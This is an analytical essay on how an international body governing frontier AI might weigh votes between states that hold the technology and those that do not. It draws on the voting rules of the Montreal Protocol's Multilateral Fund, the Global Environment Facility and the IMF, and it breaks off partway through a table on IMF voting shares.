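# Double-majority and weighted voting between states that hold a technology and states that do not

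## What does it mean to balance technology holders and non-holders by a voting rule?

Early international organisations mostly required all their members to agree on a decision. Many later ones, including the UN General Assembly, give each state one vote and decide by majority. Weighted voting gives some states more votes than others, usually because they pay more or have larger economies. Under a double-majority rule, a proposal must win two separate majorities, such as one among the rich members and one among the poor members.

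Choosing a voting rule gets awkward when only a few members of an organisation have the technology it governs. Here that technology is frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. A state is a *holder* if developers build the technology on its territory or under its law, and a *non-holder* if it lacks the technology but feels its effects or wants access to it. If each state has one vote, the non-holders can outvote the holders on measures that only the holders can carry out. If votes are weighted by possession of the technology, two or three governments can decide for everybody else.

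### Who holds frontier AI, and who decides about it now

Two states clearly hold the technology in late 2026, the United States and China. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes the race as a contest between them in which private laboratories increasingly rival states in power. The American position is much stronger. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts the US laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts, with roughly seven times the compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs the models). Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the compute advantage at nine to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute shipped worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

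It is less clear which states other than the United States and China count as holders. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. (Stanford HAI's web summary of the chapter gives 59 and 35 for the top two.) Curators judge which models are notable, considering citations and historical interest as well as capability, so one entry does not make France a holder.

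The state where a technology is located can also differ from the state where the company supplying it is legally based. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory to only one. They link Vietnam to one position through its companies and four through its territory. They point out that neither connection by itself gives a government control. Measuring "holding" is therefore a separate problem.

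No global body now makes binding decisions about frontier AI. The UN has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July and was never meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risk (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), which he wants within a year.

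There is not much more outside the UN. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its aims in general terms as cooperation and governance. China and the United States, the two main holders, have agreed on less. After their September summit, Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue scheduled for November. Inside the United States, company executives signed an agreement in September that rests mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

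### Six decisions such a body would face

A body with real authority over frontier AI would have to decide at least these things:

1. **License a large training run.** A developer wants to train a model above some size and needs permission first.
2. **Order a pause.** Developers must stop training above some level for a time. Guterres argued in September, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), that isolated voluntary pauses which nobody can verify will not address the problem.
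3. **Allow deployment, or the release of model weights.** Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own machines, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have downloaded.
4. **Share access and profits.** At Bridgetown, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.
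5. **Admit a new holder.** A state that reaches the frontier will want the votes that go with it, and the existing holders have a reason to refuse.
6. **Amend the rules**, the voting rule included.

The decisions differ in whom they hurt and in who must act on them, so one rule need not suit all six.

### The building blocks

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* keeps apart two choices that are easy to run together: how a body distributes its votes, and how many of them a decision needs. *One state one vote* and *weighted voting* are ways to distribute votes. The *threshold* is the share needed to pass a decision: more than half, two thirds, 85%. (Voting theorists often call this the "quota", but at the IMF a quota is a member's assigned share of the Fund's resources, and the word keeps that meaning here.)

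A higher threshold makes it easier for a minority to block a decision. Suppose the members have *W* votes in all and a decision needs at least *T* of them. Any group with more than *W* − *T* votes can block the decision and is called a *blocking minority*. A single member with more than *W* − *T* votes has a *veto*, whether or not the treaty mentions one. Other vetoes are explicit, like those of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

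A double majority has two thresholds, and a proposal fails if it misses either one. The two counts can cover separate groups of states, as in the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. They can also cover the same states twice, as in the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, where each state counts equally in the first count and in proportion to its financial contributions in the second.

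*Consensus* means that no member formally objects. Many organisations seek consensus first and vote only if that fails. The voting rule matters even when no vote is held, because each member knows during the talks whether it would lose one, and bargains accordingly.

In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) survey the major voting systems and judge all of them controversial and unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this less to great-power politics than to the intellectual difficulty of designing a system that lets a group decide efficiently while protecting its members' legitimate interests. With a higher voting threshold, fewer states are subject to decisions they voted against, but the body makes fewer decisions.

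### Five states, one licence

The table uses an invented body of five states, in which A and B are holders and C, D and E are not. Where votes are weighted, A has 45, B has 25 and the other three have 10 each, for a total of 100. A developer in A applies for a licence to train a very large model. A, B and C are in favour, and D and E are against. Each state votes the same way in every row.

| Rule | Count in favour | Licence |
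|---|---|---|
| One state one vote, more than half | 3 of 5 | passes |
| One state one vote, two thirds | 3 of 5 | fails |
| More than half of states, with a veto for each holder | 3 of 5, no holder against | passes |
| Weighted voting, more than half | 80 of 100 | passes |
| Weighted voting, at least 85% | 80 of 100 | fails |
| Double majority: more than half of holders and more than half of non-holders | 2 of 2 and 1 of 3 | fails |
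| Double majority: at least 60% of states and 60% of weighted votes | 60% and 80% | passes |
| Consensus | D and E object | fails |

A state's power depends on the voting threshold as well as the weights. At a threshold of 85%, a blocking minority needs more than 15 votes, so A can block alone, B can block alone, and any two of the small states can block together. If the threshold falls to 70% and the weights stay the same, A and B can pass any measure together, because C, D and E have exactly 30 votes and would need more than 30 to block it.

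The result also depends on the *default outcome*, which is what happens if no decision passes. Suppose instead that developers need no licence, and the body can only order them to stop. D and E, who dislike the training run, propose a pause. They have two of the five states and 20 of the 100 votes, so they lose under every rule in the table. Under a simple majority of states, the run goes ahead whether or not it needs a licence. Under the double majority of holders and non-holders, neither a licence nor a pause can pass, so the run goes ahead only if it needs no licence.

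### Why a holder is not a contributor

Governments wrote the best-known rules of this kind for funds, where the two sides are *contributors*, which pay in, and *recipients*, which draw money out. This division differs from the one between holders and non-holders, so replacing "contributor" with "holder" is not enough to adapt such a rule. For example, Guterres has proposed a global fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries. A rich state with no frontier developer could be that fund's largest contributor, while a holder could pay nothing into it. The rich state would still be a non-holder, exposed to other countries' models much as the recipients are.

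Technology holders can also make different threats from contributors to a fund. A contributor that dislikes the result of a vote can withhold money, which shrinks the fund and deprives recipients of help they had hoped for. A holder can withhold the technology, but it can also keep building and releasing it, and so endanger states that had no part in the decision. A blocked vote in a fund usually leaves some money unspent, while a blocked vote on a pause in an AI body allows training to continue.

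Exit also affects holders and non-holders differently. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans suggest that a free right to exit helps explain why weak states join organisations that strong ones dominate, because it insures them against later decisions they dislike. In their regression on organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously, which fits this explanation. That insurance looks weak for a state without AI, because leaving frees it from the body's decisions but not from exposure to the technology. If a holder leaves, the body loses much of what it was set up to govern.

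Non-holders can deny companies access to their customers. At Bridgetown the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, before they get access to markets. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted sales to be conditional on the buyer having the power to cut off a model in an emergency, allAfrica reports. Barbados alone is a small market, so this leverage probably depends on many states acting together.

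### The argument from capacity and the argument from consent

The case for giving holders more weight rests on who bears the losses from a decision and who can carry it out. In a pause, the states whose companies must stop lose revenue and perhaps a lead of some months over a rival. A state with no such companies loses little, so it may vote for the pause too lightly. Holders also have the inspectors, courts and technical staff where the technology is. If non-holders repeatedly outvote them on matters that only holders can enforce, the holders will ignore the decisions or leave, and the non-holders will be left with a body that cannot govern the technology.

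Under this argument, votes follow capacity, which troublingly rewards whoever builds most. The argument also assumes that governments control the capacity that earns them votes. Guterres said in Bridgetown that power is moving from states to a small number of companies and people. If he is right, a holder's promise to enforce a decision deserves some doubt. Non-holders also stand to lose from the decision, and rejecting a pause may harm a non-holder more than adopting it would have harmed the holder.

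The case for non-holders is that a dangerous technology may harm people who neither chose to build it nor could stop it, so their governments should have a part in the decisions they must live under. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that AI amounts to an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reports that he said in Shanghai the same month that every nation needs a seat at the table. He later noted that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

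A state can have a seat without having a vote. Giving each state one vote represents the people at risk only crudely, because Barbados and India count equally. A state that votes and loses under majority rule has not consented to the decision. Strictly, only unanimity secures everyone's consent, but it gives every state a veto, including those that hold the technology.

Both arguments make a better case for letting a group block decisions than for letting it impose them. It is hard to justify making holders carry out a decision that most of them reject, and equally hard to justify exposing non-holders to a danger that most of them reject. A double majority lets either group block a decision. But the non-holders' veto protects them only if a training run needs the body's permission to begin. If a run can begin without permission and the body can only order a pause, the holders can block the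 pause and the non-holders cannot stop the run.

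## How does the Montreal Protocol require majorities of both groups?

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty to control chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Decisions about how its Multilateral Fund spends money require a double majority, meaning a majority in each of two groups of states. A nearly identical rule applies to decisions about how quickly states must give up the chemicals. This second rule is the closer precedent for a body governing AI because it covers what companies may make rather than who gets a grant.

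### Who pays, who receives and who decides

The Protocol divides its parties (the member states and the European Union) into two groups. *Article 5 parties* are developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals per person, and Article 5 gives them extra time to comply. The rest are mostly industrialised countries.

Industrialised countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, on the scale that divides the UN's budget among its members, and Article 5 parties draw on it. Under *The London Amendment (1990)*, published by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, the money covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the controls. The Fund lists closing chemical plants, converting factories and training customs officers among the things it pays for. Contributors may put up to 20% of what they owe into their own projects with particular recipients.

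An Executive Committee of 14 members oversees the Fund. The Article 5 countries and the other countries each pick seven members, and the chair alternates between the two groups every year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Executive Committee*. The Committee writes the criteria for projects and approves those costing more than $500,000. It must try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the Article 5 members and a majority of the others. The purpose is to keep either donors or recipients from dominating the Fund, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* page.

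All the parties, who meet once a year, decide the size of the Fund and can use the same double majority if they cannot agree. Recipients therefore cannot outvote contributors to make them pay more. Before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, their expert panel estimated needs for 2027–2029 at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties settled on $695 million, little more than half the lower figure. The Ozone Secretariat reports that $335 million of this was carried over from earlier years, and it considers the package adequate.

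### The arithmetic of fourteen votes

Let *a* be the number of Article 5 members in favour and *b* the number of other members in favour. Two thirds of 14 is 9⅓, so with everyone voting a decision passes if

*a* + *b* ≥ 10, *a* ≥ 4 and *b* ≥ 4.

Any five members can block a decision, because that leaves only nine of the 14 votes. Four members can block one only if they all belong to the same group, because that leaves three of the group's seven votes, which is not a majority.

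When all 14 members vote, requiring a majority of each group adds little to the ten-vote threshold. Each group has seven members, so any ten votes must include at least three from each group. The group requirement raises that minimum to four. It therefore blocks a decision only when all seven members of one group are joined by exactly three of the other. There are 35 ways to choose three members from seven, and either group can be the divided one, so the requirement rules out 70 of the 1,471 possible combinations of ten or more members, or just under 5%.

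Most of the balance between the two groups comes from equal seats and the two-thirds threshold. If the Committee had ten recipients and four contributors, the recipients could supply the ten votes needed by themselves, and the contributors' only protection would be the requirement for a majority in each group.

Abstentions also make the clause more important. By the usual UN convention, a member that abstains does not count as "voting", so abstentions reduce the number of votes needed for both the two-thirds majority and the group majorities. The table assumes that all seven contributors vote while some Article 5 members abstain.

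| Article 5 members voting | Total votes needed | Article 5 votes needed | Article 5 votes needed if there were no group clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

If only three Article 5 members voted, the seven contributors would have a two-thirds majority by themselves. Without the requirement for a majority in each group, they could pass a decision that all three Article 5 members opposed.

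Abstaining is therefore much weaker than voting no. Four Article 5 members can block a project by voting against it, but if they abstain, it can pass with the votes of two of the other three Article 5 members and five of the contributors.

The Committee's terms of reference are slightly ambiguous. They include the words "present and voting" after the second group but not after the first, so a lawyer might argue that a decision always needs four of the seven Article 5 members. The treaty's rule for votes among all the parties includes the words after each group, and the table is based on the same reading of the Committee's rule.

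### Tightening the limits on chemicals

Article 2, paragraph 9 of the Protocol lets the parties "adjust" the limits on chemicals the treaty already lists. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) gives the original 1987 procedure. The parties start from an assessment of the science, the technology and the costs. The secretariat circulates any proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties must make every effort to agree by consensus and may vote only as a last resort. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice goes out.

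Adjustments take effect without ratification, which is unusual in a treaty and makes them much faster than amendments. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows the difference. The London Amendment, adopted in June 1990, took effect in August 1992, and only 65 parties had ratified it by the end of July 1993. The Copenhagen adjustments of November 1992 took effect for all parties ten months later. They required industrialised countries to stop consuming the main CFCs almost entirely by 1996, whereas the 1987 treaty had required them only to halve their consumption by the end of the 1990s.

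This power covers only chemicals already on the lists. Controlling a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By October 2023, 197 of the 198 parties had ratified every amendment except the newest, according to *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers environmental negotiations. The newest, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, added HFCs, the greenhouse gases that many manufacturers had adopted in place of CFCs.

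When a group blocks an adjustment that would tighten a limit, it must still comply with the old limit, whereas blocking a pause on AI training would leave no such restriction in place.

### From half of consumption to half of each group

Under the 1987 treaty, an adjustment needed the votes of two thirds of the parties present and voting, and these had to represent at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. The treaty did not mention group majorities. It counted the same states twice, once by number and once by consumption, where the Global Environment Facility uses number and money. States that together consumed more than half of the chemicals could block any tightening of the controls, however many others wanted it.

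The 1987 text had an even stricter test for going backwards. The cut of one half in CFC consumption would happen automatically unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. So the large consumers could stop a new cut more easily than they could cancel the one already in the treaty. (A state's "consumption" here means its production plus imports minus exports.)

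The London Amendment deleted the consumption test. It kept the two-thirds vote and also required a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the other parties voting. Because this was an amendment and not an adjustment, the new rule at first applied only to states that had ratified the amendment.

The treaty texts do not explain why the parties changed the voting rule, but the drafts and the rest of the London bargain suggest a reason. UNEP's *Report of the Legal Draft Group on Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), from a UN Environment Programme meeting that March, offered two alternatives. One kept the consumption test and also required the support of two thirds of the Article 5 parties, which would have preserved the large consumers' power to block and given developing countries a strong blocking power of their own. The other removed the consumption test and kept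 one vote per state with a two-thirds threshold, which would have left the large consumers with no special protection. The final wording adopted in London falls between the two and gives each group the same protection.

In London the developing countries also obtained the Multilateral Fund, and under the amended treaty their capacity to comply depends on the money and technology they receive. A voting rule that left decisions to the largest consumers would have fitted badly with that bargain. China and India had not yet joined the Protocol, but both did within about two years. Equal standing in votes was probably one of the concessions that brought them in, though it is hard to tell how much it mattered.

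Judging by the timetable, the industrialised countries probably had their own reason to drop the consumption test, although the drafters did not record one. Their deadlines came ten years before those of the developing countries covered by Article 5, so their share of the remaining consumption would fall sharply. If each vote had used current figures, the test would eventually have given the developing countries the power to block decisions. More generally, when votes depend on use of whatever is being controlled, the states that comply first can lose their voting power first.

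The new clause matters much more in a vote of all the parties than in the Committee, because the two groups are so unequal in size. Suppose that all 198 parties vote and 144 of them are Article 5 parties, the number of countries eligible for the Fund in 2011. Two thirds of 198 is 132, so the Article 5 parties could pass an adjustment without any votes from the 54 industrialised parties. The group clause prevents this by requiring at least 28 of those 54 votes, which means that 27 industrialised parties, about 14% of all parties, can block an adjustment. The clause adds no protection for the Article 5 parties in a full vote, because even with all 54 others in favour, a proposal would still need 78 Article 5 votes to reach 132, and that is already more than half of 144.

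### When a developing country becomes the main producer

To qualify under Article 5, a party must be a developing country, a term the article does not define. It must also have consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person per year of the chemicals on the first list, either when it joined or at some time before 1 January 1999.

Three features of this test allow a major producer to enter the developing group and stay there. The limit is per person, so a country of a billion people could use almost 300,000 tonnes a year and still qualify. Exports do not count as consumption, so a country can also make large amounts for sale abroad without approaching the limit. The qualifying period ended in 1999, so the definition does not remove a country that later grows rich or builds an industry.

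China has become the largest producer of HFCs but remains an Article 5 party, eligible for grants and with no duty to contribute. In October 2023 the United States proposed reclassifying it as a developed country. China called this an attempt to politicise the treaty and wanted the item off the agenda, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023). Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau said that only a state itself can ask to change groups. Australia and Canada defended the United States' right to raise the matter, and Japan argued that the Fund's financing should reflect how economies have developed. The parties left the item on the agenda in brackets, pending informal talks. According to the Bulletin, states had changed groups before, usually by giving up Article 5 status, but always at their own request. In 2025 China was again on the Executive Committee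 as one of its seven Article 5 members, which also included Lesotho and Togo.

The groups no longer divide countries by wealth either. In the Committee's 2026 membership, Kuwait is among the recipients and Kazakhstan, a poorer country, is among the contributors.

The case for separate majorities is that each group has its own interests and should be able to refuse a measure. Once a major producer sits with states that produce nothing, the Article 5 majority no longer represents either kind of country. China's vote counts for as much as Lesotho's, so the rule formally gives the biggest producer little protection. China can help to block a measure that most of the small states want, but it cannot do so alone, and a majority of Article 5 parties could help to pass an adjustment that mainly burdens Chinese factories.

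In practice, the habit of deciding by consensus protects an individual state more than the voting rule does. HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and atmospheric measurements indicate higher emissions than countries report. In November 2025, one delegation wanted the treaty's scientists to explain the gap in eastern China that began around 2015. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes strong disagreement over whether to name a region, and the negotiators removed the reference. The gap remained a year later, when the parties adopted a decision encouraging states to share emissions data voluntarily.

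### Has the Committee ever voted?

The Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee apparently took no votes in its first twenty years. Reed (2011), who worked for the Fund's secretariat, told the designers of another fund in *The Multilateral Fund Governance, Business Model, Access and Resulting Overall Achievements* that the Committee had always decided by consensus. By then it had approved $2.6 billion for developing countries, so the record covers a great deal of business. The Ozone Secretariat's web page describes the Committee as deciding by a two-thirds vote with separate majorities, but that is the rule for when consensus fails and isn't evidence that a vote took place. The record since 2011 is less clear, so it would be too strong to say that the Committee has never voted.

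The parties as a whole have also worked to avoid a contested vote. At their 2025 meeting, they had to fill the seats on the Implementation Committee, a separate body that deals with compliance. Czechia nominated itself for the Eastern European seat and Russia objected, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2025). Instead of voting, the parties postponed the entire committee's election to an extraordinary meeting the following July. Also at the 2025 meeting, Kazakhstan nominated itself for a seat on the Fund's Executive Committee, and nobody objected.

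## How does the Global Environment Facility combine a count of states with a count of money?

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, including work under the UN conventions on climate change and biodiversity. When its Council cannot reach consensus, a proposal passes only if its supporters make up 60% of the member states and have contributed 60% of the money. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the GEF does not divide its members into groups for the vote.

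### From World Bank pilot to separate institution

France proposed a fund of this kind in 1989, according to IISD's *69th Meeting of the GEF Council* (2025). In 1991 the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and the UN Environment Programme started the Global Environment Facility as a pilot with about $1 billion. The World Bank ran the pilot under its own voting system, in which a country's votes depend on its shareholding.

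Developing countries disliked this arrangement. According to *International Environmental Financing* (Lattanzio 2011), a report for the US Congress, they doubted that a programme set up and controlled by donors would serve their interests, and they wanted UN-style majority decisions. Donors wanted votes to follow contributions. The two sides had already accepted a double majority in the Multilateral Fund, and in Geneva in March 1994 they agreed on another, which counts both states and contributions. The GEF also became a separate institution, although the World Bank still holds its money as trustee.

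### Consensus first, then two counts

Paragraph 26 of the founding document, the Instrument, sets out the procedure. GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) has the current text. The Council must first make "all practicable efforts" to reach consensus. If it fails on a matter of substance, any one member may require a formal vote. The proposal then passes if it wins

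- at least 60% of the total number of participants (the member states), and
- at least 60% of total contributions.

Under the GEF's revised rules of procedure (GEF, 2024), members receive the motion in writing and vote on it at their next meeting. The Council normally meets in June and December, so a dissatisfied member usually waits about six months for a vote. Members vote by roll call, and the public summary of the meeting records each state's position.

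One percentage is calculated from the total number of member states and the other from total contributions, regardless of which states attend. An abstention therefore counts against a proposal as much as a no vote does, unlike under the Montreal Protocol.

The Council has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and 2 from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. They represent constituencies of very different sizes. *Governance of the GEF* (Pérez del Castillo, 2009), an evaluation based on interviews with nearly all the Council's members, found ten constituencies with a single country each, many of them large donors. One member represented 16 Caribbean countries and another 14 Pacific islands.

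In a formal vote, each Council member casts the votes of the states they represent, and may split them if those states disagree. In the count of states, the Caribbean member would have cast 16 votes, and the member for a single large donor one. In the count of money, the donor would have had far more weight than those 16 states together.

So the 16–14–2 division has no effect on who wins a formal vote, but it does affect whether the Council can meet. A meeting needs two thirds of the members, or 22, so 11 can prevent one by staying away. The developed countries and the developing countries each have enough seats to do this.

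### Seventy-five states, or three or four donors

The GEF has 186 participants. Sixty percent of 186 is 111.6, so a proposal needs 112 states and any 75 can block it.

Donors that account for more than 40% of contributions can block a decision. Donors had pledged $24.9 billion by September 2025, excluding some side-financing of the pilot, according to the trustee's report for the GEF (2025). Forty percent of that is just under $10 billion.

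No donor comes near that figure. The United States, Japan and Germany have made the largest pledges, according to Devex's *The world's largest international climate funds*. Lattanzio's budget figures show that the US administration asked Congress for $175 million for 2011 and got $90 million. The fund had roughly $1.1 billion a year at the time, so even the full request would have been only 16% of the total. Japan handed over a promissory note worth about $150 million in the autumn of 2025. If that was one of four equal yearly payments, Japan's pledge for 2022–2026 came to about 13% of the total.

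Three donors could block a proposal together if their shares of contributions averaged a little over 13.3%. The three largest donors are probably close to that, but these figures are too rough to show whether they reach it. Adding a fourth large donor should be enough. The smallest group that could block a proposal by its contributions is therefore probably three or four states.

The table shows how the two counts work together if there are 40 contributors and the other 146 states have never contributed. Devex reported that 40 countries had pledged money by about 2019.

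| States in favour | Share of states | Share of contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 contributors and nobody else | 22% | 100% | fails |
| All 146 non-contributors and nobody else | 78% | 0% | fails |
| All 40 contributors and 71 others | 59.7% | 100% | fails |
| All 40 contributors and 72 others | 60.2% | 100% | passes |
| Everyone except four donors with 41% of contributions | 98% | 59% | fails |

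Neither donors nor recipients can pass anything alone. Donors can block a decision with two fifths of the money and recipients with two fifths of the states, but four finance ministries can coordinate much more easily than 75 governments spread across a dozen or more constituencies. Of the recipient countries that Pérez del Castillo's team interviewed, 74% were unhappy with how the constituencies worked. They complained of rare meetings and poor consultation, and some said that their representative ignored their needs.

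The power to block matters most when a project needs the Council's approval to go ahead. If four Council members complain that a project breaks the GEF's rules, the chief executive must bring it to the Council and may then endorse it only if the Council finds that it complies. If the Council cannot reach consensus, that finding needs both 60% majorities, so a few large donors could stop the project by withholding their votes.

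### Contributors count twice

The first count covers every participant, including contributors, although it is often described as the recipients' protection. In the fourth row of the table, a proposal passes with the support of 72 of the 146 non-contributors, slightly less than half, because contributors' votes also count toward the 60%. If only non-contributors were counted, the proposal would need 88 of them.

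The Montreal Protocol's separate majorities would not allow that result. On these numbers the two rules differ only slightly, and the difference depends on how many states contribute. If only the 29 states that paid into the 2022–2026 round counted as contributors, a proposal would need at least 83 of the other 157 states, which is more than half. Still, the GEF's rule guarantees recipients only that 75 states can block a proposal, and if the recipients are divided, some of those 75 may have to be donors.

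The GEF can count votes without first deciding which side a state is on. India and South Africa both paid into the fund in the autumn of 2025, and IISD reports that both are also among the countries covered by a mercury programme the Council approved that June. Under a rule with two groups, somebody would have to assign each of them to one, and the dispute over China in the Montreal Protocol shows how hard it is to revise such a choice later. At the GEF, a recipient that starts to contribute keeps its vote in the count of states and gains weight in the count of money.

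The constituencies still separate recipients from non-recipients. This division affects seats and the choice of co-chair, but not how formal votes are counted.

### Old contributions keep their votes

The second count uses everything a state has contributed since the pilot began in 1991, including payments to the pilot's trust fund and the value of certain other financing that governments gave alongside it. Counting that other financing may have helped the United States, which put no money directly into the pilot. The Instrument refers to *actual* contributions, so a donor should get no votes for a pledge it never pays. Arrears stood at $240 million in September 2025, about 1% of all pledges.

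A donor that stops paying loses its weight very slowly. Suppose it has a share *s* of total contributions *C*, and the other donors then add *R* in a new round to which it gives nothing. Its new share is

*s* × *C* / (*C* + *R*).

Donors have pledged an initial $3.9 billion for the four years from July 2026, according to the GEF. With *C* at $24.9 billion, a donor with 15% of the votes that paid nothing in this round would still have 13% at the end of it. If every later round were the same size and the donor continued to pay nothing, its share would take more than 25 years to fall by half.

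New donors gain votes slowly. A state with no past contributions that paid a fifth of the new round would get 2.7% of the votes in the count of money. If it went on paying a fifth of every round, it would still have less than 8% after 16 years.

One can defend this rule because past donors built the institution, and a cumulative total keeps the balance of votes from shifting sharply whenever a government changes its aid budget. A donor that has paid for thirty years would also have reason to resent losing its say after one bad year. But the rule weakens the link between votes and new contributions, which keep the fund going. According to the trustee's review for the GEF (2026), new pledges for 2022–2026 were $4.64 billion, so the initial total for the next round is about 16% lower. Whichever donors account for that fall will keep nearly all their votes.

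The Montreal Protocol's old consumption test could have had the reverse effect, because the states that cut their consumption first would have been the first to lose voting power. A test based on total past consumption would have protected those states, but it would also have left power with states that no longer had much at stake.

### Has anyone asked for a vote?

The Council had never held a formal vote when Pérez del Castillo reported in 2009, and Lattanzio found the same in May 2011. Later sources are less explicit. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of the GEF Partnership and Governance Structure* (2018) and the GEF's announcement of the December 2025 Council meeting (GEF, 2025) both describe decision-making as consensual, but neither rules out that the Council has held a formal vote since 2011.

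Choosing a chief executive would be an obvious occasion for a vote, since it is hard to compromise between candidates. The Council chose Monique Barbut unanimously in 2006, according to GEF's *Chief Executive Officer and Chairperson, Global Environment Facility*. GEF's *Carlos Manuel Rodríguez reappointed CEO and Chairperson of the Global Environment Facility* describes the 32 Council members as having "elected" Rodríguez to a second term, but it gives no tally, and the word alone does not show that they used the double majority. In August 2026, the Council picked Diego Mesa Puyo, a former Colombian energy minister, after a selection committee had screened candidates, and the announcement does not mention a vote.

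The meaning of consensus is not entirely clear. Lattanzio describes it as an agreement that resolves or at least eases all minority objections. Pérez del Castillo found that much depends on the chairs, who might accept anything from unanimity to a simple majority. Some interviewees complained that a minority of members had pushed through a new system for dividing grants among countries without proper debate. Pérez del Castillo also thought that the weighted votes influenced decisions even though nobody cast them.

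Donors have more direct ways to exert influence. Every four years they hold talks on how much to give and what the money is for. In the 2009 interviews, 74% of respondents thought these talks largely shaped the strategic objectives and priorities that the Council later adopted. Most donors and recipients saw this as inevitable. In June 2009, the Council agreed to let four representatives of recipient countries into future talks.

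A separate 60% test applies to new money. The 2022–2026 round took full effect only in December 2022, when donors responsible for more than 60% of its contributions had deposited formal commitments, though the Council could start spending some of the money once commitments reached 20%. A donor that stops contributing keeps its votes in the Council but has no part in this second test. The World Bank's executive directors must also authorise each round. In June 2026 the Council endorsed the latest package and sent it to the directors for adoption, according to GEF's *Joint Summary of the Co-Chairs* (2026).

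Changing the double-majority rule requires an amendment to the Instrument, which the Assembly of all 186 participants must approve by consensus. The Assembly meets once every four years. The Council must first recommend the change, and the World Bank and the two UN agencies must adopt it afterwards. Because the Assembly needs consensus, any participant, however small and whether or not it has ever contributed, can block changes to the 60% thresholds and the cumulative count.

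## How does quota-weighted voting at the IMF and World Bank distribute power?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial crises, and the World Bank lends for development. Unlike the GEF, both take most decisions by a single count in which richer members have more votes. The United States has about a sixth of the votes at the IMF, which is enough to veto the most important decisions, including any change in its own share.

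### How an IMF member gets its votes

Every IMF member has the same number of *basic votes*, plus one vote for every 100,000 SDRs (the IMF's unit of account) of its *quota*, the amount it must contribute to the Fund. Basic votes now make up 5.5% of the total, down from 11% at the IMF's founding, according to Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques in *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*.

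Suppose basic votes are a fraction *b* of all votes and there are *n* members. A member with a fraction *q* of all quotas then has this share of the votes:

*v* = (1 − *b*) × *q* + *b* / *n*

The IMF splits basic votes equally among its 191 members, so each gets about 0.03% of all votes. This makes up most of a very small state's votes but almost none of the United States' votes.

The American, Japanese and Chinese shares in the table's first column come from *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025), which also reports that Germany's quota equals that of the whole African continent. Germany has about 5.6% of all quotas, so Africa's share is also about 5.6%. India's share is about 2.6%. The last two columns apply the formula above to two larger shares of basic votes that Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques discuss, with quotas unchanged.

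| Member | Share of votes now | If basic votes were 11% | If basic votes were 14.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 15.6% | 15.0% |
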